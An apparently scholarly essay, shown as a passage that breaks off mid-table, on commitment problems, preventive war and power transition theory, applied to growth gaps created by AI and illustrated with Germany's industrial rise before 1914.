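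Suppose two patient firms each have a 70 percent chance of winning a price war at the moments when they are strongest. If neither goes bankrupt, each will sooner or later have such a moment, so each can expect about 70 percent of the monopoly profit by waiting for it and then attacking. These shares add up to 140 percent, so the firms cannot both get them if together they can earn no more than a monopolist would. Peace therefore cannot last long enough for both to reach their strongest moments, and the firm that is stronger at the start attacks immediately. The weaker firm would promise it most of the future profits to prevent the attack, but would break that promise after becoming the stronger one.

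With a growth gap, the advantage changes hands once and predictably instead of moving back and forth. The actors that are strong now still have the same reason to attack, and they can be surer that their position will get worse. This may be why Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is easier when something preserves an existing inequality. The strong then do not need to fear losing their position, and the weak will not become strong enough to break a promise.

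In Wiseman's model, a firm counts as patient when its strength changes quickly compared with how fast it discounts the future. Actors that would keep the peace while power shifts over decades may therefore behave like his most patient firms if power shifts within a few years, even if they discount the future at the same rate as before.

The exact condition for his result is that a firm's best chance of winning, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of what the firms could earn together. This condition fails if the firms' joint profit is large enough relative to the monopoly profit. In one of his examples, two firms at opposite ends of a market each serve the customers nearest to them, and together they earn twice what either could earn alone. Even a firm certain to win would then get no more than its half of the joint profit. This matches the upper limit in the bargaining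 model, since a winner who can keep only half of what the two sides had together gains nothing by fighting.

Wiseman also finds that new competitors can help keep the peace. An outsider may be willing to enter the market and fight a single firm but not a group, so a firm that destroys its rivals may lose their help against the next challenger. In his historical cases, firms sometimes fight to the end. During a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826, the line that Cornelius Vanderbilt ran cut its fare to zero and added a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed. Yet many industries keep several firms for a long time, which Wiseman attributes to impatience or the possibility of new entrants. He expects the danger to be greatest where firms could soon be forced out, for example in a new industry that requires large capital investments. Frontier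 AI companies fit that description quite well.

### When the others cannot see the growth

In the models so far, everyone can see the shift in power coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro drop this assumption in their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, and they treat the shift as something a state chooses to invest in. If the investment is visible and would shift power enough to justify a preventive war, the threat of that war deters the state from investing, so the others have no need to attack. If the investment is hard to detect, the state may be tempted to make it in secret. The others may then attack on mere suspicion, sometimes when no buildup exists.

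A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how little suspicion may be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose a secret programme would raise a rival's chance of winning by 50 points, and both sides are patient. If the other side believes with probability q that the programme exists, attacking at once is worthwhile when q × 0.5 > d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2, q must be above 50 percent, but with d = 0.05, just over 10 percent is enough. Less destructive methods of attack, such as sabotage, could therefore make mistaken attacks more common.

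AI development seems closer to the hidden case than armies or factories are, because research productivity is so hard to observe. But making the growth visible would not always be enough for peace. Deterrence works in Debs and Monteiro's model because the state can choose not to build up its power. An actor whose growth also brings in most of its income would lose far more by stopping than a state that cancels a weapons programme, so it would be harder to deter.

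### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the commitment problem with 470 students in Nanjing. Each of the 20 rounds had two stages. In each stage, a rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens with a declining player, who either accepted the offer or fought. A fight cancelled all offers, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

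The declining player could expect 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. The researchers then changed one feature of the game at a time. The table shows how often the declining player fought in the first stage.

| Version of the game | Expected tokens from fighting at once | Prediction | Fought at once |
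|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise for the second stage | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages first | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | War | 71.8% |

The size of the shift, the ability to make binding promises and the cost of war all had effects in the predicted direction. The rising players also behaved much as the theory assumes. In the basic game, they offered all 10 tokens in the first stage 54 percent of the time, then offered an average of less than half a token in the second. They could announce a non-binding plan for the second stage beforehand, but these announcements did not affect whether the declining players fought.

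The predictions were much less accurate about how often war would happen. Binding promises should have eliminated war but reduced it by only 12 points, partly because rising players offered a total of fewer than the necessary 11 tokens 42 percent of the time. When they offered at least 11, declining players still fought in 32 percent of cases. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because a cautious player should prefer a guaranteed 11 tokens to a gamble with the same average. Some players may have wanted a larger share.

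Exchanging messages reduced war by 28 points, more than twice as much as binding promises did, although in theory messages should have no effect. Abbink and colleagues found that players used the messages to agree on an equal split of the 20 tokens, with the declining player receiving either 5 in each stage or all 10 in the first. If it receives all 10 before power shifts, it does not have to trust the rising player later. A real rising power could offer this only if it had enough to hand over at the start.

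A high cost of fighting also deterred war once players had some experience. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, the declining player fought 7.8 percent of the time if war cost 9 tokens, compared with 65 percent if it cost 1. Abbink and colleagues note the awkward implication that states could make preventive war less likely by making war more destructive.

The experiment's results are encouraging for diplomacy, but the players were dividing tokens worth a few dollars, and an equal split was an obvious compromise. Their power also returned to its starting point every round, even when the same two players stayed together. A declining player who had accepted a poor deal could fight in the next round with an 80 percent chance of winning, and the rising player had to consider this. Outside the experiment, a rival that has fallen behind an actor whose growth compounds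 does not regain its earlier chance of winning the following year.

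## Do rising powers cause wars, and is AI growth a case of the same thing?

Most evidence on how real states react to a lasting growth gap comes from the great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Scholars usually interpret it using power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski formulated in the 1950s. According to this theory, a major war is most likely when a fast-growing country catches up with the leading one. Organski was thinking of countries that industrialized late, whereas AI may speed up the growth of a country that already leads.

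### Catching up as a cause of war

Organski divided national development into three stages. In the first, potential power, a country may have many people but is poor and mostly agricultural. In the second, the transitional stage, it industrializes and its power rises quickly. In the third, power maturity, it is rich and still growing, but countries that industrialized later now grow faster. A large latecomer can therefore overtake the leader even if the leader makes no mistakes.

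Organski and Kugler (1981), in *The War Ledger*, contrast this idea with balance-of-power theory. They point out that balance-of-power theorists rely on alliances because they treat each country's own resources as largely fixed, so a country can become much stronger only by gaining allies or dividing its opponents. Organski and Kugler instead trace war to differences in countries' size and growth rates. Balance-of-power theorists expect peace when the main rivals are about equal and an attack by the stronger side when they are not, whereas Organski and Kugler expect war near equality, started by the weaker side. They argue that the challenger is dissatisfied because the dominant country and its friends shared out the benefits of the international order before the challenger became powerful, and that near parity it can hope to win.

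To test this, they used national output as the measure of power and compared pairs of leading countries over periods of roughly twenty years, from the later nineteenth century to the 1970s. They counted four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Among the strongest contenders, five of the ten observations in which one country overtook the other ended in war, and none of the ten without an overtaking did. Overtaking therefore looked nearly necessary for a major war but far from sufficient. The evidence is weaker than twenty observations suggest, however, because the five that ended in war involve at most four wars, so at least one war was counted more than once.

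Organski and Kugler also found that defeated countries recovered to about where they would have been without the war in less than two decades. They called this the phoenix factor. It suggests that even a successful war against a rising country may not restrain it for long if its sources of growth survive. But a delay of ten or fifteen years matters much more if the winner's resources double every two or three years in the meantime.

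### Decline and disappointed expectations

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives more attention to the leading country. Defending its position becomes more expensive, its people consume more of its wealth, and its technology spreads to its rivals. The leader can respond by trying to raise more resources, cutting its commitments, or attacking a rising rival before losing its advantage. Gilpin therefore gives the declining leader a motive for war, while Organski and Kugler mostly attribute that motive to the challenger.

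Doran, in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, puts the danger at moments when a country's relative position stops following its earlier trend. His starting point is that a share of a total has an upper limit, so it cannot keep rising at the same pace. The odds formula for two groups shows this clearly:

yearly gain in share ≈ gap × s × (1 − s)

With a growth gap of 30 percentage points, the faster-growing actor gains about 4.8 points of share a year when it holds 20 percent, 7.5 when it holds half, and 4.8 again when it holds 80 percent. Its rise speeds up and then slows, even though the growth gap stays constant.

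If there are more than two growth rates, a country's share can also rise and then fall. Suppose three countries hold 70, 25 and 5 percent of all resources and grow at continuous rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent a year. The second country's share rises to about 37 percent after 27 years and then falls, because the third country has become large enough to raise the average growth rate above the second's 5 percent.

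Doran's four critical points are the bottom and top of the cycle and the points where the rise and the decline begin to slow. Governments plan by extending the recent trend, so at a critical point they suddenly have to revise their expectations. The further ahead they have planned, the larger their error. Fear and overreaction then make war more likely. He counts nine critical points among the great powers in the twenty years after 1885.

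With so many critical points, however, almost any war in that generation would have followed one. Doran also accepts that the change at an inflection point is too gradual for anyone to identify confidently from the power trend alone, so it is hard to see why it would shock a government. His arithmetic is more convincing than his account of how governments react, and it has an awkward implication for AI. If one actor keeps a constant growth gap over everyone else, its rise first slows when it holds half of all resources and is already predominant.

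Doran is also sceptical of coalitions against growth, writing that "in the long term rising power cannot be artificially halted". He would let a rising state have more status and responsibility but oppose any illegitimate demands, such as claims on territory. This approach seems more promising for a state whose share of power will eventually peak than for one whose share could keep rising past half.

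### Which side has a reason to fight?

A rising challenger can usually get better terms by waiting, so it is unclear why it would attack at or before parity. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy examines the declining state's motive for attacking. He expects it to be stronger when the state expects to decline quickly and end up far behind, thinks a later war is probable, and could win now with acceptable losses. The state could seek allies instead, but Levy thinks great powers hesitate to rely on alliances for long-term security. He also notes that alliances deal with the symptoms of a growing threat, while military action sometimes offers hope of dealing with its source, although the true source is often economic.

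In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Woosang Kim and James Morrow question whether a predictable shift in power gives either side a reason to fight. In their model, a rising state presses its demands whenever it expects to gain by doing so, and it gets concessions as its power increases. Grievances therefore do not accumulate as it catches up with its rival, and nothing special happens at parity. War depends on its expected costs and on how each side views the changing risks. This conflicts with the commitment problem only if power shifts too fast for concessions to keep up, which is the case that matters most for AI.

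Kim and Morrow add that nobody starts a war expecting it to be long and bloody. They argue that power transitions cause small wars, which become large when linked disputes draw in other powers, as happened after Austria declared war on Serbia in 1914. If so, a growth gap could help start a war but would not explain how large it became.

Domestic politics may also matter. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. Declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on the challenger's form of government.

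*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) goes further and rejects most of power transition theory's empirical claims. It finds that transitions are rare, usually peaceful, and seldom the result of different rates of economic growth, and that wars have caused transitions more often than transitions have caused wars. If they are right, history contains few cases of the process the theory describes.

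### Twelve power shifts

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) compares twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. In each, the two countries' relative GDP changed by at least 20 percent over about a decade, and the declining country's planners saw the rising country as their main enemy in the region.

| Declining | Rising | Period | Decliner's strategy | Parity or overtaking? | Who began the war |
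|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany | 1860–1870 | Maneuver | Yes | France |
| Japan | Russia | 1880–1904 | Maneuver | No | Japan |
| Germany | Russia | 1890–1914 | Maneuver | Yes | Germany |
| Germany | Soviet Union | 1925–1941 | Maneuver | No | Germany |
| Japan | United States | 1933–1941 | Maneuver | No | Japan |
| Austria | Russia | 1890–1914 | Attrition | No | Austria |
| France | Germany | 1880–1914 | Attrition | No | Germany |
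| Britain | Germany | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Germany |
| France | Germany | 1929–1939 | Attrition | No | Germany |
| Britain | Germany | 1925–1939 | Attrition | Yes | Germany |
| Britain | United States | 1860–1914 | Attrition | Yes | No war |
| Russia | Germany | 1870–1890 | Attrition | Yes | No war |

Ten of the twelve shifts ended in war, and the declining state began six of those wars. Power transition theory does badly, correctly predicting both whether war occurred and who began it in only two cases. It also does badly on whether war occurred at all, since war broke out in four of the six cases with parity or overtaking and in all six cases with neither.

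Lee's own explanation, the decliner's military strategy, correctly predicts seven cases. A maneuver strategy uses surprise to strike at weak points and paralyse the enemy's command, whereas attrition wears the enemy down by force. Maneuver offers a chance of quick victory, but a growing opponent will soon have enough troops to cover its weak points. Because the plan must also stay secret, the riser underestimates the decliner and offers too little to prevent an attack. Secret access to a rival's data centres could have the same effect, because the rival's improving AI might soon close the weakness and revealing the access during negotiations would make it useless.

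The sample is too small to show which explanation is right. Lee's rule is that decliners attack if they have a maneuver strategy and otherwise do not. Judged only on whether the decliner attacked, it is right in eleven cases and wrong about Austria. A rule based on Schweller's argument, that authoritarian decliners attack and democratic ones do not, is also right in eleven cases and wrong only about Russia, if Britain and the French Third Republic count as democracies.

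The cases are not independent, either. Germany appears in eight of them, and the two world wars account for eight of the ten wars. Germany in 1914 counts as both declining relative to Russia and rising relative to Britain and France. The labels are also open to dispute, since Levy describes Japan as the rising side in 1904.

None of the five declining democracies attacked, but if each had a one in three chance of attacking, five peaceful decisions in a row would still happen about 13 percent of the time. If 1914 and 1939 each count as a single episode, there are only three decisions, and the figure is 30 percent. Lee's cases also cannot be used to estimate how often growth gaps lead to war, because he includes only countries that already saw each other as enemies. They do give good reason to doubt that parity is the main danger sign, and to look closely at the side that is falling behind.

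### When the leader speeds up

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) proposes using power transition theory to analyse competition between the United States and China. The theory treats power as the product of population, economy and political capacity, and AI could affect all three. This seems a reasonable place to start, but the theory's prediction depends heavily on which country's growth AI speeds up.

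If a leader has twice its follower's resources and the follower grows 5 percentage points faster, they reach parity in about 14 years. If AI raises the follower's growth advantage to 30 points, this takes only 2.3 years. This is the pattern Organski described, but with much less time to adjust. If AI instead gives the leader a 30-point growth advantage, the leader has four times the follower's resources after 2.3 years. The two move further from parity, the theory's usual warning sign, even as the follower has more to fear.

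*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build superintelligent AI would defeat its own purpose, cites a war game in which countries that were behind in such a race regularly turned to direct military conflict. The players' decisions are only weak evidence about real governments, but Lee's table contains some similar cases. Russia already had a larger economy than Japan in 1904 and than Austria in 1914, and the United States had a much larger one than Japan in 1941. In all three cases, the smaller country was falling further behind and began the war.

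These cases count somewhat against Levy's suggestion that weaker states seldom fight preventive wars. His reasoning still matters, because a weak state has a poor chance of winning and less left to lose from further decline. Under the bargaining condition, if the leader has a two in three chance of winning, its chance can rise by at most a third. The follower would therefore attack only if war destroyed less than a quarter of future benefits. An accelerating leader may therefore be more likely to provoke sabotage or limited strikes than all-out war.

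Lee leaves out the period after 1945 because nuclear weapons may have changed how states react, but he notes that the Soviet Union declined relative to the United States between 1970 and 1985. This is probably the closest precedent for a follower with nuclear weapons falling further behind the leader. The two countries never went to war directly, but one case cannot establish that nuclear deterrence was the reason.

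*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not work. But the paper suggests that a state might still accept some danger of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, citing American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. It says this is especially likely if the rival's AI models are visibly improving themselves at great speed.

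Much then depends on whether AI could make nuclear deterrence fail. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that it could. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, but they add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to act in a crisis.

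Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, applies to AI the "Thucydides Trap", the pattern in which a state's rise alarms its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places the three at the high extreme. Cai's *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that shared supply chains, shared risks and ties between technical communities make pure confrontation between the United States and China unlikely.

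Schweller's finding would suggest that it matters who leads in AI, because the declining state would be authoritarian if the United States pulled ahead and democratic if China did. But the finding concerns wars, and Levy also counts a limited attack by a democracy, Israel's air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, as preventive action. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, does not rule out such a response to AI and recommends that American policymakers rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI.

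### Does inventing the technology bring the growth?

All of this assumes that a lead in AI becomes a lead in power. *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024) argues that the most important inventions are general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after spreading slowly through the whole economy. The standard explanation of how new technology changes the economic balance instead gives the advantage to the country that dominates innovation in new, fast-growing industries.

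In Ding's history of the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in the chemical industry, but the United States gained more overall by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. A century later, Japan did very well in electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. The countries that gained most had a few leading inventors and also enough trained engineers to put a technology to use in ordinary firms.

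If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build a very capable model may gain little at first, and rivals would have more time to adjust than the 2.3-year example suggests. That would not necessarily favour the follower. In a book discussed in a Wire China interview, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. The most likely result might then be that the leader slowly pulls further ahead. CNAS also warns that human-level AI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military capability and influence at a reasonable cost.

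AI may differ importantly from electricity because a developer can use its own models to do AI research before most other firms have adopted them. Its research capability could therefore start to compound long before national output does. This makes Ding's argument stronger for a country's total resources than for a single company's research capability. The argument is also less reassuring to a rival government than it might seem, because a government that fears the later gains may act while they are still only a forecast.

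## How did other powers respond to Germany's industrial rise before 1914?

Before the First World War, German industry was growing faster than that of Britain and France, but German leaders feared that Russia would outgrow Germany. The period therefore shows both how other powers formed a coalition against a fast-growing state and how that state behaved when it expected to fall behind.

### How fast was Germany gaining?

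In the table, steel and pig iron are in millions of metric tons a year and the other figures are percentages. Each capability share is a percentage of the total for six European powers, including Austria-Hungary and Italy.

| Measure | Germany | Britain | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1871–75 average | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Steel, 1886–90 average | 1.82 | 3.32 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
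| Steel, 1913 | 18.94 | 7.79 | 4.69 | – |
| Pig iron, 1871–75 average | 1.95 | 6.56 | 1.27 | 0.39 |
| Pig iron, 1886–90 average | 4.22 | 7.88 | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| Pig iron, 1912 | 17.87 | 8.89 | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| World manufacturing, 1870 | 13.2 | 31.8 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| World manufacturing, 1913 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Lowest capability share, 1871–1914 | 15.5 (1877) | 21.8 (1913) | 13.0 (1914) | 12.2 (1871) |
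| Highest capability share, 1871–1914 | 27.6 (1913) | 38.4 (1876) | 20.9 (1871) | 30.6 (1905) |

The early steel averages come from Sundbärg's *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* (1904), which is too old to cover Russia on the eve of the war. The 1913 steel figures come from NBER's *Steel Production for Great Britain*, *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for France*, and *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for Germany and Luxemburg*, which counts the two countries together. Pig iron is the better basis for comparison because a later Swedish handbook, *Sweden*, has one series for all four countries. The manufacturing shares come from Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, which lists Germany's 1913 share as both 15.7 and 17.7 percent.

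Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, calculated the capability shares from an earlier version of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. The index averages a country's shares of military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel, urban population and total population. Correlates of War warns that the quality of the data varies greatly between states and years. The index can be a poor guide to who would win a war. Russia's score peaks in 1905, when Russia had mobilized against Japan and was losing.

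Germany made 19 percent of the four countries' pig iron in the early 1870s, 29 percent in the late 1880s and almost exactly half in 1912. Throughout, its output grew about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than that of the other three combined. Projecting the gap of the first fifteen years forward from 1888 would have correctly put Germany's share at half in 1912. The same calculation gives very different dates for the other measures.

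| Measure | Germany compared with | Growth gap | Germany reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig iron | Britain, France, Russia | 3.7 points a year | About 1912 |
| Manufacturing | Britain, France, Russia | 1.7 points | About 1942 |
| Capability index | Five other European powers | 2.0 points | About 1960 |

The last estimate runs from Germany's lowest year to its highest, so it probably overstates the gap. On the capability index, Germany and its allies Austria-Hungary and Italy would have held 46.5 percent even if all three had peaked in the same year. Britain, France and Russia together therefore always had a majority.

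Growth alone can't have been enough to provoke a coalition. The United States raised its share of world manufacturing from 23.3 to 35.8 percent between 1870 and 1913, a much larger gain than Germany's. No European coalition formed against the United States, which was an ocean away and had a small army.

### What brought the coalition together?

France and Russia combined first, forming an alliance between 1892 and 1894. *Buildup to War*, an encyclopedia article, says they aimed to contain Britain's colonial empire and to defend themselves against the growing strength of Germany and Austria-Hungary. German growth was therefore part of the motive, but the timing suggests that diplomacy mattered more.

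In his secret *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, the British Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907) credits the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck with keeping France and Russia apart while he was in office, partly through a treaty with Russia. Bismarck fell in 1890, and France and Russia formed an alliance within four years. Germany's share of iron output had been rising at much the same pace since the 1870s, so its growth does not explain why France and Russia waited until the 1890s.

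French leaders certainly feared Germany. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a study for the US Army, names fear as the motive for French military spending from 1891 to 1913. But fear of a German attack need not have come from German growth, since France had already lost a war to Germany in 1871, when both countries' steel industries were very small.

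Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente of April 1904. Crowe denies that the agreement was aimed at Germany. Talks had begun in early summer 1903, before anyone expected Japan to cripple France's Russian ally, and the German chancellor told his parliament that he had no objection to the agreement. Crowe was defending his own government's policy, but the dates support him. He accepts that both governments must have seen a wider benefit, since settling old quarrels gave them more freedom in dealing with other countries.

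Germany's conduct then gave the agreement a new purpose. In 1905, with Russia beaten, Germany cited its interests in Morocco to threaten France with war. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, lost his post, and his successors were ready to make concessions. According to Crowe, Germany could have won France over at this point. Instead it left French overtures unanswered and insisted on an international conference on humiliating terms.

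France turned back to Britain and asked for a military alliance. Britain refused but warned Germany that the British public would probably demand intervention if Germany attacked France over Morocco. Crowe concludes that Germany's attempt to break up the Entente directly caused it to become a means of resisting Germany.

Britain's convention with Russia in 1907 had the least to do with German growth. Crowe, writing during the negotiations, justified them as he did the agreement with France, by pointing to serious disputes that the two empires had to settle. Rose's *Between Empire and Continent* describes work by the historians Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, who argue that Britain sought both agreements mainly to protect its empire. Russia could threaten India's north-western frontier, which Germany could not. On this view, Britain was making peace with the rivals that could do it most harm,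 and Germany's isolation was largely a side effect.

Rose finds this view too narrow and argues that British leaders saw their imperial and European problems as one. In any case, Britain's motives made little difference to Germany's position. Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, warned in 1901 that real sympathy between Britain and Russia would put the other great powers in a very inferior position.

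An older explanation attributes Britain's change of policy mainly to the battle fleet Germany began building in the late 1890s. Rose reports that naval historians have since questioned this. They find that British naval policy also responded to high costs and new technology, and aimed to stay ahead of all modern fleets, especially the French and American ones. The fleet is also hard to classify as either growth or conduct, because Germany's industry made it affordable but its government chose to build it.

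### What the coalition left alone

Crowe came closer than most to fearing growth itself. He thought Germany might be deliberately trying to dominate Europe and the seas, or might only want to expand its trade and influence and leave the rest to the future. He argued that Britain did not have to decide which was true, because German dominance achieved through peaceful development would be "as formidable a menace" as deliberate conquest.

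Crowe's advice was surprisingly mild. He thought Britain should let Germany increase its trade and shipping, acquire coaling stations, invest abroad and build whatever fleet it thought necessary. Britain should resist only when Germany harmed British or allied interests, and should convince Germany that Britain would build two warships for every German one. He also did not want Germany to become weak, because France and Russia might then dominate Europe.

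A serious weakness of this policy is that a growing state meets no resistance until it harms others, and by then it may be too strong to stop. Crowe apparently relied on the two-to-one rule to prevent this at sea. But to keep a fixed naval ratio against a faster-growing economy, a country must spend a rising share of its output, and by 1913 Germany made 2.4 times as much steel as Britain.

Germany needed a large army mainly because of France and Russia, and this helped Britain. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wrote in 1908 that Germany could not have a great army and a great navy at the same time, in a passage that Tessman and colleagues quote. The coalition therefore limited German sea power by making Germany divide its resources, but it did not reduce those resources.

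France and Russia had agreed to share military plans. By the end of 1912, Britain had accepted responsibility for France's Atlantic coast and had an understanding with France about sending troops to the continent if Germany and its allies attacked. The three countries made no comparable effort against German industry, and they hardly tried to slow the buildup apart from Britain's talks with Germany on the pace of shipbuilding. Trade continued, and Britain left its market open even to German steel that undercut British steel. Germany's pig iron output doubled between the early 1900s and 1913.

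Crowe's memorandum suggests a reason unrelated to profit for Britain to keep its markets open to Germany. A country with the strongest navy can threaten every other country with a coast, so the rest of the world might combine against it. Crowe thought other countries tolerated British supremacy partly because Britain let them trade freely. Closing its markets to hold Germany back might have frightened the countries whose help Britain needed.

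The coalition did more to speed up Russia's growth than to slow Germany's. France lent money for Russian railways, which could help Russia catch up without taking anything from Germany. This was probably the only coalition policy that affected growth, and it alarmed German leaders.

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, countries can restrain a fast-growing rival because its investment leaves it short of reserves. Germany did not have to expose itself this way. Castillo and colleagues found that neither Germany nor France dramatically raised the share of output it spent on its military between 1870 and 1913. A growing economy that spends a constant share on its military can add factories and soldiers at the same time. Germany's rivals therefore never had a period when Germany was rich in factories but poorly defended.

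### The German fear of Russia

German leaders thought that delay favored them against Britain. The diplomat Count Bernstorff argued that if Germany had to fight Britain, "every hour by which the struggle is postponed is a gain for us". They came to believe the opposite about Russia. According to the foreign secretary, the army chief Helmuth von Moltke told him in 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still do fairly well. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that year that "the future belongs to Russia, which is growing and growing".

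The industrial figures only partly support him. From the late 1880s to 1912, Russian pig iron output grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than Germany's, but it was still less than a quarter as large. At that rate, Russia would have needed another century to catch up. It had fallen further behind between the late 1890s and the late 1900s, when German output grew about three times as fast as Russia's.

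The military danger to Germany was much more immediate. Russia had an army programme due for completion around 1917, and new railways would bring its troops to the border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilize, so the plan could fail if Russia mobilized even a few days faster. Lee's argument about surprise attacks applies here, since such a plan may stop working long before the rival catches up in overall strength. Germany's chance of winning could fall quickly even if its industrial lead hardly changed.

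Changing estimates of Russia may have made the shift look even faster. Tessman and colleagues model leaders as revising their view of a rival slowly in normal years and abruptly after a crisis or defeat. In their model, German leaders heavily discount Russian power after Russia's loss to Japan, then sharply raise their estimate from about 1910. The researchers compared the model with German diplomatic documents and judged that 13 of 18 references to Russian power between 1904 and 1913 supported it, with three more ambiguous. The sample is small and comes from a translated selection, and the researchers who built the model also judged the documents. But a sudden reassessment explains the urgency of 1914 better than the slow trend in iron does.

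The bargaining condition for preventive war shows how optimistic German leaders had to be. Suppose they thought their chance of winning would fall from 60 percent in 1914 to 45 percent in 1917. With a discount factor of δ = 0.98, war would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than about a tenth of all future benefits. A quick victory might have met that condition, but the actual war certainly did not.

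### Was 1914 a preventive war?

The German historian Fritz Fischer and the political scientist Dale Copeland both think that German leaders chose war in 1914 partly because they expected to be in a worse position later. They disagree about why this mattered so much to Germany. Fischer, whose books started a long dispute over German responsibility, argues that Germany wanted to expand and become a world power, and that Russian rearmament limited the time it had to do so. Copeland argues that even a government that wanted only security had a reason to fight, because Germany was militarily the strongest state in Europe and expected Russia to overtake it.

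In Copeland's theory, as Lee summarizes it, a declining state facing several great powers will start a preventive war only if it has a marked military advantage and expects the rising state to gain a similar one. Without that advantage, it would exhaust itself while the states that stayed out gained. Lee objects that a state with such an advantage should be able to get concessions, because its rival has strong reasons to avoid fighting. If Lee is right, the theory predicts war in the situation where diplomacy should work best.

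The commitment problem is one answer to Lee's objection. Russia could have given way over Serbia in July 1914, but it could not have made a believable promise about how it would use its army after 1917. A concession on the Balkans would not have removed the cause of Germany's fear. Limiting the army programme might have helped more, but Russia would have had to accept lasting inferiority to a state that had just threatened it.

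Other historians doubt that Germany set out to fight a preventive war. Some argue that its leaders backed Austria-Hungary in the hope of a local war with Serbia and misjudged how Russia would respond. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* spreads responsibility among all the powers, and Rose argues that Britain did much to make the system unstable. Moltke's remark is strong evidence of what the army chief wanted, but he did not decide alone. Bethmann Hollweg's pessimism may have made him willing to risk a general war without making him seek one.

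Germany also let a better opportunity pass. In 1905 Russia had lost to Japan and was facing revolution, yet Germany only threatened France, and even Crowe, a severe critic of German policy, thought it had not really meant to fight. Supporters of the preventive-war interpretation can reasonably reply that Russia did not look like a rising power in 1905, so there was nothing to prevent. This reply fits Krainin's finding that war may come just before a shift in power rather than when the rival is weakest. But it makes the interpretation harder to test, because the interpretation can then explain both peace in 1905 and war in 1914.

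The evidence is strongest for the limited claim that fear of Russia made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914 than they had been a few years earlier. It is harder to say whether ambition or fear drove their wider policy. Castillo and colleagues find that both drove German military spending from 1891 to 1913, along with a wish to win support at home through an aggressive foreign policy.

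Germany's motives affect how one judges the French loans to Russia. If Germany was mainly ambitious, a stronger Russia was a sensible deterrent that needed a few more years to work, but if Germany was mainly afraid, the loans gave it a reason to attack before Russia grew stronger.

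## Does a technological lead widen or shrink when growth accelerates?

Germany's share of iron output before 1914 was easy to project because the gap in growth rates hardly changed. Such a projection fails if growth accelerates, because the gap then changes as the actors grow. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's growth a fixed number of years later. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's at any moment is then the factor by which the leader has grown during that lag.

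If a follower is five years behind a leader on the same growth path, and both grow exponentially at 3 percent a year, the leader is always 16 percent larger. If both instead add one unit a year, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks. The leader is twice as large when it has 10 units and the follower has 5, but only about 5 percent larger when they have 100 and 95. If growth is superexponential, the percentage advantage widens, because the leader grows by a larger factor in each successive five years.

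Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates this with a formula in which an actor's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the starting size, and the growth rate at any moment is k × Y. Suppose k is 0.05, the leader starts at 1, and the follower starts at 0.8.

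| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
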